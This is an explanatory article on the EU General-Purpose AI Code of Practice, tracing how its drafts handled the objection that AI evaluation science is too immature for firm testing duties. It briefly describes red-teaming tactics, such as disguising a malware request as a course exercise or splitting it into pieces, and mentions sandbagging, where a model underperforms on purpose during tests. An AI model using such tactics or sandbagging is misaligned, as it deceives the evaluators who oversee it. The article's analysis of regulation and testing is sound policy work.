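# The evaluation-immaturity objection in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

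## What the AI Act requires and how the Code was drafted

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of rules for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, after thirteen independent experts had spent about nine months drafting it. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The longest of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, concerns the models most capable of causing large-scale harm, and much of it covers how to test them. During the drafting, some respondents argued that the science of such testing was too young to support firm duties, a question the Act had already partly settled. The reply was that the Code should require the best methods available at any given time, so that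 the requirement would rise as methods improved.

### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become a component of many other products. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of these models, starts from computing power. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Office counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

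The Act places heavier duties on a much smaller group of models, which it classes as having systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale from the model into everything built on it. The European Commission describes systemic risks more briefly as "risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced" models at any given time. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

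According to Steptoe, a model can enter this group in two ways. Either it has what the Act calls high-impact capabilities, meaning it is at least as capable as the leading models of the day, or the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about twelve days to perform that many. The think tank CSET (2025) listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the threshold.

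The training-compute threshold is a proxy for capability. A provider can estimate training compute before testing the model, so classifying a model as posing systemic risk doesn't usually require a science of evaluation, but meeting the duties that follow does.

### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do or causes. CSET names three common kinds, and they work quite differently. (The figures in the examples here are invented.)

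A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A tester might give a model 400 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work with viruses and count the right answers. If the model gets 300 right, it scores 75%, and anyone with the same questions and settings can repeat the test on another model. The score measures how well the model answers questions about laboratory work, not whether it could help a person do that work.

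In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, people or other AI systems try to make a model misbehave. If a model refuses a plain request to write malicious software, a tester may present it as an exercise for a security course, or split it into harmless-looking pieces and combine the answers. An attempt that works reveals a real weakness, but if every attempt fails, the provider knows only that these testers did not find one with the time and tools they had.

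A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, or with a safe substitute for it. Researchers might recruit 80 people without biology training and randomly assign them to two groups of 40. Both groups attempt the same harmless laboratory procedure with internet access, and one group can also use the model. If 12 people succeed with the model and 6 without it, the success rates are 30% and 15%, and the uplift is 15 percentage points. Such a study comes closer than a benchmark to measuring what regulators worry about, but it takes much more time and money. With groups this small, chance could also explain a fair part of the difference.

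### The four duties in Article 55(1)

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* contains the extra obligations for providers of models with systemic risk. Its first paragraph has four points:

- (a) perform model evaluation, including adversarial testing that the provider conducts and documents, in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
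- (c) keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, document them, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Point (a) also requires providers to carry out the evaluation "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Almost all of the later dispute can be traced to that phrase, whose two requirements can conflict. A protocol becomes standardised once testers have agreed on it and run it the same way each time. The state of the art is whatever the best researchers can do now, and in a young field they may have agreed on very little. The article does not specify what a provider should do when the newest methods have no standard form, or when the standard ones are out of date.

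Article 55 names only one kind of evaluation, adversarial testing. It does not mention benchmarks or uplift studies, and it sets no number of tests, minimum effort or level of statistical confidence. CSET made a similar complaint about point (b), calling the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should meet its requirements. The Code was meant to fill that gap. Its drafters could decide how specific to make it, but they could not remove the duty to evaluate, which the EU's legislators had already enacted. Anyone who thought the science too immature for any binding duty was therefore objecting to the Act itself.

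### What binds and what is voluntary

Article 55 applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. The Code is one way to show compliance. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request) is published.

The preamble to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, and the chairs kept this clause in the third draft. The Commission could therefore, in principle, find that a company had followed the Code and still breached Article 55. Under another clause in both preambles, providers remain responsible for dealing with risks for which the Code contains no specific measure. Leaving out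 a testing requirement because the method was not ready would therefore have shortened the Code without making the provider's legal position any safer.

Article 55(2) of the AI Act reserves the "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company complies, for harmonised standards. Some commentators have overstated the benefits of signing the Code; CSET, for example, wrote that the Code offers this presumption. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories only a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance some other way. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for proving compliance.

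A provider that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which sets out the duties for all general-purpose models, contains the same rule. A non-signatory therefore has to build its own case that its evaluation protocols and tools meet the standard in point (a), and the Commission is unlikely to accept less. CSET expected the Code to signal the depth and rigour that regulators want from everyone. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, similarly interprets the Office's first letters to mean that it expects companies either to have signed the Code or to have complied with its three chapters by another route.

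### The drafting, from summer 2024 to July 2025

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and set a deadline of early May 2025 for the Code. The Commission opened a public consultation that summer. It closed in September with 427 submissions, according to the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The AI Office left the drafting of the Code to thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, whom it selected for their expertise, experience and independence. It required that they have no financial interests in the outcome. They were divided among four working groups, the first on transparency and copyright and the other three on systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, which had the main responsibility for evaluation, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio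 chaired the group on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. Companies, academics, civil society groups and government representatives also took part. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) put the number of participants at around 1,000. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

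Work on the Code began in October 2024, and the first draft followed in November. The chairs described it as light in detail and invited written comments until 28 November. A survey on that draft received 354 submissions. The second draft was published on 19 December 2024, and its survey received 336. The third draft, published on 11 March 2025 with comments due by 30 March, stated that it still lacked the clarity expected of the final version. The final version was published on 10 July 2025, nearly ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May.

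The three submission counts indicate how much interest the process attracted, but their sum is not the number of respondents, because the same organisation could respond each time. The counts also don't break down how many respondents raised the maturity of evaluation, or which side they took.

### When the duties began, and who signed

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the Code came out. For models already on the market by then, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). All four of CSET's examples are in this older group.

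The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. During that year a provider could be in breach of Article 55, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Access matters most for the argument over testing, because the regulator no longer has to take a provider's results on trust. To help it judge those results, the AI Office has a panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the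 University of Oxford, whose work includes model testing and evaluation.

The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement started. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the law, but did not change Article 55 or the dates for general-purpose models. It also rewrote the provision on codes of practice. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publish its assessment of the code's adequacy.

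The AI Office soon used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by November.

Both of those companies have signed the Code. Euronews (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. TechInformed noted that no company on that early list was based in China. The European Commission's running list has since named 21 full signatories, including Anthropic and Cohere. The Commission regards the Safety and Security Chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models, so most of these companies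 will never have to use it.

xAI, the developer of Grok, signed the Safety and Security Chapter and nothing else, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused the whole Code, on the ground that it restricts innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Neither decision is much evidence about the evaluation dispute. xAI accepted the one chapter that contains the testing duties and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", while Meta's complaint, as the press reported it, was about European regulation in general.

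## The objection and the reply to it

Microsoft made the objection most fully in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It argued that "AI evaluation science and standards are nascent", that few outside experts can assess a model for systemic risk, and that the criteria for judging whether an outside test is valid are still being developed. It asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional and to drop the proposed qualifications for a provider's own testers.

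The paper has no company name on it, but it is in the German parliament's lobby register. Microsoft's register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), shows that the company sent the paper to the German economics ministry on 8 April 2025. The same entry lists a two-page paper on the second draft, which Microsoft sent in February.

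### The case for holding back

If evaluation methods are as unsettled as Microsoft believed, a rule that prescribes one will keep companies using it after researchers have found something better. Microsoft gave an example in the February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. The second draft expected providers to commit a specific percentage of engineering hours to assessing risk. A company that automated most of its red teaming might need far fewer hours for the same coverage, but it would still have to fill the quota.

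Safety staff are also scarce, and required tests and reports can take their time away from more useful ones. A group of model providers complained about this in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which Google lists among its own filings in its register entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). The providers wanted to repeat evaluations only after material changes to a model, not every six months. The third draft would have required providers to send the AI Office capability forecasts and assessment plans four weeks after notifying it of a model, in most cases before training had finished. Microsoft objected to this timing because it expected the result to be "premature, incomplete, and misleading".

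The last premise is that immature evaluations leave companies without legal certainty. If two competent teams test the same model and get different results because one gave it better tools or more time, a company cannot know which result the regulator will accept. The joint paper's signatories also objected to promising to follow AI Office guidance and templates that did not exist yet.

These premises support some conclusions much better than others. Lock-in is a reason not to prescribe a testing method, but not a reason to skip testing. A shortage of outside assessors is a reason not to require them for every model at once, though the shortage may ease as demand grows. Microsoft questioned the validity only of outside tests, but if nobody can yet say what makes an outside test valid, the same doubt applies to the tests a company runs on its own model.

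### What respondents asked for

Three quite different requests can follow from the claim that the science is young:

- **No firm duty yet.** Companies should not have to evaluate models for systemic risk until the methods mature.
- **No prescribed methods.** Companies should have to evaluate, but should choose how.
- **No compulsory outside testing.** Companies should have to evaluate, but should not have to bring in outsiders.

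Hardly anyone wanted to delay the evaluation duty itself. The companies wrote in their joint position paper that providers "should be required to do ongoing evaluations" suited to a model's capabilities. Microsoft also accepted that the Act requires providers to evaluate and assess risks. The Code's drafters had no power to grant a general delay in any case, because the duty comes from the Act.

Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models, came closest to asking for a delay, though only for some risks. The third draft listed four risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk would have to assess. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted that developers can measure one of them, cyber offence. For the other three (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control), it saw "no way to prove meaningful due diligence" based on an established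 scientific consensus. It suggested moving these three to a list of "other types" of risk, at least until the Code's next review in two years. It also argued that the risks were remote, and described loss of control as close to science fiction. The safety incidents about which the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic happened more than a year later.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, wanted something similar before any draft existed. Its *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* recommended that the AI Office treat the Code like a software product, starting with a minimum version that contained only duties companies could already meet and extending it in cycles. It also recommended focusing those duties on "known and observed risks" rather than speculative ones. That would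 have delayed some testing duties, perhaps many, but the Center did not argue that evaluation in general was too immature to require. It recommended that the Code adopt the testing protocols of the international network of AI safety institutes.

Requests for freedom of method were more common. Microsoft wanted "outcome-oriented" measures throughout. It opposed requiring formal credentials, such as a PhD, for evaluation teams, because nobody had shown that credentials make someone a better evaluator, and because in a large company researchers may design a test that security engineers then run. It also wanted to limit non-English tests to languages that the provider claims to support, since good test material outside English is hard to find. CCIA, a technology trade association, likewise called the rules on evaluation teams "highly prescriptive" in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on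 its Disruptive Competition Project blog.

The industry groups agreed most firmly that outside testing should not be compulsory. Microsoft proposed that the Code merely encourage an outside assessment before release, and only if three conditions hold: the model poses additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacks the expertise to assess them, and it can find qualified assessors. The joint paper proposed a similar test with two conditions, one of which was that the provider lacks in-house expertise or information. Under either proposal, the Code would not even encourage a company with a strong internal team to bring in outside assessors, however dangerous its model.

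CCIA objected mainly on legal grounds, writing that negotiators had explicitly rejected mandatory external assessment while drafting the Act. DOT Europe, another lobby group, also told Kroet, in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*, that the Act contains no such obligation. Microsoft added that recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lets providers choose between internal and external testing. If these groups are right about the law, their argument holds however mature the science of evaluation is, so their opposition is weak evidence that the science is immature.

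Others wanted stricter requirements for outside testing. In its entry in the German lobby register (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, called for compulsory testing by qualified, independent third parties. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) thought the third draft was already too lenient because it let companies avoid outside assessment by citing their own expertise or "similarly safe" models.

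### What a government tester found

All the companies that called for lighter testing duties would have had to pay for heavier ones. The UK's AI Safety Institute (the AI Security Institute since February 2025) is a better source for checking their main premise because it is a government body that tests models but doesn't sell them. It described its early work in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, after publishing results on four large language models and testing several systems before release.

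The institute's staff judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. One reason was the difficulty of elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. The staff used better prompts, extra tools and additional training, but thought they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to approach what a determined attacker might achieve. They also had to use substitutes for the most dangerous tasks, because directly testing whether a model can help cause mass harm would itself be dangerous, and each substitute needs evidence that it represents the real task. Finally, they could not safely generalise from one area to another, because they had found that a model's performance varied greatly between branches of cyber security.

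The time that testing takes made these problems worse. Automated tests take a few days, but the institute had low confidence that they reveal a model's most advanced abilities. Full red teaming by experts, sometimes with an uplift study, can take several weeks. The institute planned to run the quick tests on every model and the slow ones only where the quick ones raised concerns. This plan works if the quick tests rarely miss a danger, which the institute listed as an open scientific question.

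So Microsoft was right about the state of the science, but the institute still saw value in outside testing. Its staff wrote that independent testers can check companies' safety claims without a conflict of interest, find weaknesses that developers miss, and advance the science by approaching the same problems in different ways. A test can be useful even if it can't certify a model as safe, because a red team that gets past a safeguard shows the developer something to fix. The institute did not discuss whether the law should compel companies to accept such tests, and as a tester it had an interest in more testing.

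The institute asked for a version of the model without safety training, the ability to switch safeguards off, and permission to fine-tune. The companies behind the joint paper wanted to confine outside testers to an API, which lets them send requests and receive answers without seeing the model's inner workings. The companies called deeper access "a red line" because of the risk to security and intellectual property. The two positions are partly compatible, since a company can offer fine-tuning and a model without safeguards through an API. But a tester who gets only the public version can't find out what the model would do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

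### The case for a requirement that rises

The chairs had set out most of the reply before companies wrote these papers. In the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, they listed principles for the rest of the drafting. One, headed "Future-Proof", was to balance concrete requirements against the flexibility to update them. The drafters could refer to sources that change, such as incident databases, consensus standards and AI Office guidance, rather than write a particular test into the Code, and expect providers to keep up with those sources. When a better method appeared, the requirement would change without anyone amending the text.

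A requirement to use the best available method answers the lock-in argument, because a company has to abandon a poor method as soon as a better one is available. On this view, the quota of engineering hours was a drafting mistake. Hours worked are a proxy for how well a company has looked for risks, and the chairs had warned in their own principles against using proxy metrics unnecessarily.

The Act strengthens the reply because it requires providers to evaluate their models whatever the Code contains. Deleting the Code's details would leave providers with the same duty and less guidance on how to meet it, so it would be a poor way to reduce legal uncertainty.

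The chairs also treated uncertainty as a reason for stricter measures. Their principle of proportionality called for such measures for more significant risks and for "uncertain risks of severe harm". The Center for Data Innovation wanted duties to follow observed risks, but the first observed case of a risk such as a biological attack could be a catastrophe. The chairs were also considering "if-then" rules, under which a model found to have a certain capability would need specific safeguards. Applying these rules would require evaluations. Proportionality also limits the duty, since the chairs wrote that no burden should be excessive for its purpose and that the requirements should reflect differences in providers' size and capacity.

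Finally, a requirement can help the science mature. If every provider of an advanced model needs good tests, more people will earn a living designing them, and the shortage of assessors should shrink. The chairs wanted companies to share safety tools and best practices for the same reason. The joint paper's signatories opposed compulsory sharing of risk-assessment tools, citing intellectual property and competition, and did not want outside assessors to be able to publish their results. This was the weakest part of the industry's position, because both restrictions would slow the research whose immaturity the signatories gave as a reason for caution. Hugging Face, by contrast, criticised the third draft for discouraging companies from sharing evaluations.

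Some evidence suggests that the proposed measures were feasible. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety and security measures with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures, which makes it hard to argue that the draft as a whole was infeasible. But the paper did not assess whether any company complied, and a company can publish a description of a poor test.

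*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) surveyed experts, who rated external scrutiny and proactive evaluation among the key ways to reduce systemic risk. These ratings are informed opinion and don't measure how well the methods work. Several of the researchers who ran the survey, including Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which was lobbying for compulsory external tests.

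### Two problems with a moving standard

A company needs to know what a standard requires before it can comply. When the final Code came out, Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, welcomed it as simpler than the early drafts but called its testing duties very extensive and vaguely worded. Industry was partly responsible for the vagueness, since Microsoft had asked for fewer prescriptions, and a less prescriptive rule gives companies less guidance. The chairs had the same conflict in their own principles. They wanted providers to understand as clearly as possible how to comply, but they also wanted rules that could change quickly.

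Enforcement has the same difficulty. If a provider relies on a benchmark and an academic group then publishes a test that finds dangers the benchmark misses, somebody has to decide whether the new test is required and from what date. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide this. They wrote nine months after the Code appeared and about three months before enforcement was due to begin.

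The memo proposed three criteria based on precedent in EU law. A method should be available, meaning that providers can feasibly adopt it; proportionate, meaning that its effectiveness is weighed against its burden; and verifiable, meaning that people outside the company can check the claims made for it. The Future Society, a think tank that co-wrote the memo, also recommended in a summary of it, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), that the AI Office keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures. A register would solve much of the compliance problem, because a company could look up what the regulator expects. But it would also bring back some risk of lock-in, because an outdated entry could protect a company that used an outdated test.

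In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, worried that the standard would not move far enough and argued that the draft largely codified what big American technology companies were already doing. If "best" means the best that leading companies currently do, those companies can meet the standard without changing anything, and can keep it low by not improving. Stelling and colleagues' results are as consistent with this criticism as with the case for feasibility, since a measure with precedents at five companies is achievable partly because it requires little that is new.

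The lobbying added to Küsters's concerns. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* describes an investigation in which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had structural advantages from early in the drafting. Küsters also thought that cutting back external audits would favour dominant companies, because they can more easily audit themselves. Hugging Face feared for smaller developers too. It expected that well-resourced companies would produce test results loosely related to each listed risk, whether or not the results meant much, and that small and open developers could not.

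Eder and colleagues tried to answer the criticism by separating the state of the art from company practice. On their reading, a method becomes state of the art when the wider expert community has validated it, for example through peer review or independent reproduction, not when providers have accepted it. That would stop leading companies from limiting the standard they are held to, provided enough people outside those companies have the access and money to develop better tests.

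### Where the two sides part

The sides agree on more than the tone of the submissions suggests. Nobody claimed that current tests can prove a model safe, and almost nobody wanted companies to stop testing. One disagreement is whether a weak test is better than none. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a weak test flags 5 of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 5 of the safe ones. Of the 90 models that pass, 5 are dangerous, so the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 10% before the test to under 6% if it passes. That is useful to know, but it is very far from proof of safety. The test does harm if companies treat a pass as proof and drop precautions they would otherwise have taken, because the 5 dangerous models that passed are then released with less protection than if they had never been tested. The value of a weak test therefore depends heavily on what a company may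 do after its model passes.

The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of uncertainty. If the law requires tests before the methods are good, companies face extra work, delays and false alarms, which may be hardest on small developers. If it waits, the public bears the risk that a dangerous model goes unnoticed. The Future Society invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that uncertain or elevated risks justify more demanding measures even at greater cost. This seems right for the gravest risks, since a company can recover from a wasted month of testing. The argument is much weaker for repeating every test every six months on a model that hasn't changed.

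The remaining dispute is over who decides what counts as state of the art. Microsoft wanted providers to choose the most suitable methods themselves, depending on the model and the company's circumstances. Eder and colleagues would let anyone propose a better method and have the AI Office rule on it, with help from its panel of scientists. If a university laboratory published a better test and the Office accepted it, the requirement could rise for every signatory. Under Microsoft's approach, each company would decide whether to use that test.

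## What the drafts and the final Code say about evaluation

In each draft, the chairs gave a different answer to who decides what counts as a good evaluation. In the first, which the European Commission published in November 2024, they required "best-in-class" evaluations with high scientific rigour but defined neither term. Their open questions included what makes a method an adequate fit for a given risk and when providers should deviate from the gold standard of rigour. They also asked how the Code could take into account "the current immaturity of the industry" of outside evaluators. So the chairs themselves raised a version of the objection about three months before the first of Microsoft's papers.

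In December, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) defined a state-of-the-art evaluation as one that most AI safety researchers would count among the best indicators of a model's capabilities, tendencies or effects. It also proposed numerical key performance indicators (KPIs), which the chairs called preliminary. For the highest tier of risk, 80% of the evaluations in a provider's report had to be state of the art, and the provider had to show that half had been reproduced. Engineers also had to spend at least 75% as many hours on elicitation for that tier as on the provider's largest non-safety project.

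A provider can meet percentage targets like these without improving its evaluations. For example, a provider with ten evaluations, seven of them state of the art, could pass the 80% target by deleting two of the other three, which would leave the AI Office with less information. The chairs removed every KPI in the third draft. In their notes in the European Commission's text, they usually gave the reason as "specification gaming", which means meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose. They added that counting engineering hours seemed inappropriate for the size and structure of many providers, and would also have been insufficient.

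The third draft was only partly the shift from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations that LexisNexis (2025) described, because the chairs also tightened an academic standard. In the second draft, providers had to aim for the quality of scientific peer review, with conference-level scrutiny of key results on the most severe risks. In the third, the evaluation results providers reported to the AI Office had to be as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine learning conference or a top-quartile journal. The final text drops that comparison.

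The third draft also called the state of the art in systemic risk assessment "under-developed". Microsoft had argued for lighter duties on much the same premise, but the chairs used it to justify an additional duty. Where necessary, providers had to do exploratory research and open-ended red teaming as well as the known tests. The final Code keeps open-ended testing but has no separate duty to research better methods.

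| Text | Standard for evaluations | Evaluation teams | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Best-in-class", undefined | Qualified for the relevant risk | "Sufficient" independent expert testing |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Among the best in the view of most AI safety researchers, with numerical targets | Machine learning skills and access to experts on the risk | Required if the provider cannot show that the model adds no risk beyond those on the market, or lacks expertise |
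| Third draft, March 2025 | State of the art, with the rigour of a leading journal or conference | Several members who each hold a listed qualification | Required under set criteria; a provider that found no assessor had to explain why |
| Final Code, July 2025 | "At least state-of-the-art" | Listed qualifications are only indicative | Required unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the provider finds no qualified evaluator |

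The chairs said the second draft's rule on outside testing responded directly to feedback. Providers had told them that the ecosystem of assessors "remains nascent" and that they feared de facto pre-approval, while other respondents wanted mandatory testing. So the chairs required outside testing only in certain cases and let providers rely on their own tests if they found no assessor. The final text omits the third draft's exception for in-house expertise, which WITNESS had criticised.

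### The standard in the final text

The glossary, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online with the rest of the final text, defines three terms for judging methods. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best at a given time. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and an appropriate method can be best practice, state of the art, or something beyond both.

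Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, so best practice is not enough. This partly answers Küsters's worry that leading companies would set their own standard, since the definition of state of the art does not depend on what providers accept. But the definition doesn't name anyone else to decide, and in practice the provider chooses first. Under Measure 10.1, the provider must keep a justification for relying on a particular method and give it to the AI Office on request.

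Recital (a) of the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says providers should expect to often need state-of-the-art methods or better. A less advanced method is enough only if it can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, if a model fails nearly every basic question about virology, even with good tools and prompts, its provider may not need an uplift study to conclude that it can't help anyone build a biological weapon. If the model gets most of them right, that result doesn't rule out the risk, and the provider has to run a more advanced test.

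Recital (f) acknowledges that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". It also treats a more efficient method as an advance in the state of the art if the provider can demonstrate equal or better safety. A company that automates its red teaming, as in Microsoft's example, could benefit from this, but it would first need good evidence that automated red teaming finds as much as manual red teaming.

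Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data. Its stated consequence is that providers should consider where current trends in adoption and research are heading when they identify risks. The recital does not bar the release of a model whose risks are uncertain. Release decisions fall under Measure 4.2, which lets a provider proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable under Measure 4.1.

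### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3 applies to the full risk assessment that a provider must complete before release and repeat on certain later occasions. Between full assessments, the provider can run lighter tests, such as automated ones, that don't meet the appendix's standards, and investigate further if the results raise concerns. The UK institute had planned to divide its own testing similarly.

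A full evaluation must have three qualities. Internal validity means the result is as accurate as scientifically possible within the test itself, without flaws such as too small a sample or test questions that leaked into the training data. External validity means the result is calibrated well enough to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions.

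The elicitation must also be at least state of the art. A provider has to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and the tools the model will have in normal use. It has to minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it is being tested.

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The appendix lists the following only as indications of expertise: a PhD or equivalent experience, authorship of a published and recognised evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. If the field is "nascent", experience in a neighbouring field can count. The appendix also suggests that a team needs at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

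Outside evaluators must also test the model unless the provider searched early and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model qualifies for the second exception only if it scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.

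The second exception looks too generous. A reference model can be any model that was on the market before the Code appeared, even if nobody assessed it under the Code, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The third draft included a related shortcut, but only for models derived directly from one that had been through the Code's own process. The chairs warned in that draft that too broad a definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole". The final definition is broader and relies heavily on quick tests, in which the UK institute had low confidence.

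### An inconclusive uplift study

Suppose a provider tests whether its model helps people complete a harmless substitute for one step in making a biological weapon. With the model, 9 of 20 people succeed (45%), compared with 6 of 20 without it (30%), a gain of 15 percentage points. The standard error of that gain is √(0.45 × 0.55/20 + 0.30 × 0.70/20), or about 0.15, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −15 to +45 points. This range includes both a decrease in people's chance of success and an increase to more than double.

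The provider can't treat this result as a pass, because a statistically insignificant difference falls far short of conclusively ruling out a risk, which recital (a) requires before a provider can use a less advanced method. The study also has a problem with internal validity, since the glossary's examples of how to show it include large enough samples and statistical power. A study of this size would detect a true gain of 15 points only about one time in six. The Code sets no minimum sample, so 20 people per group is not automatically a breach, but the obvious remedy is a larger study. With 80 people per group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to roughly 0 to +30 points.

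The 15 points could also be an underestimate, for instance if participants used a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. The provider has to check for this and consider how the harmless procedure differs from the real one.

Measure 4.1 then requires the provider to compare the risk with tiers it defined in advance. Suppose its next tier, where its own rules call for stronger safeguards, starts at a gain of 25 points. The estimate of 15 is below that, but the provider must include a safety margin for the limits of its assessment, such as weak elicitation or the poor record of similar tests. With a margin of 5 points the model stays below the tier, and with 10 it reaches it. If the provider uses the top of the interval, the model is far above the 25-point threshold. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and take these uncertainties into account, so it does not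 specify which choice is right.

If the provider held a public call for outside evaluators for 20 business days and found nobody qualified, Appendix 3.5 would allow it to go ahead without them, but it would have to count the missing test as additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A margin of 5 points would then be harder to defend. This is a better answer to the shortage of evaluators than the second draft's, which required only an explanation.

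If the provider decides that the risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 prohibits it from releasing the model until it has added safeguards and reassessed the risk. If it decides to release the model, it must give the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons, its safety margin, the results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also list foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold.

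Even after release, Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. One example it gives is a development that materially improves the state of the art in evaluation methods. If a university published a much better way to measure uplift, the provider might have to reassess a model already on sale.

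### Which requests the final text met

The chairs gave reasons for many of their changes in the second and third drafts, but the final chapter includes none. A match between a request and the final text therefore doesn't show that the request influenced the text.

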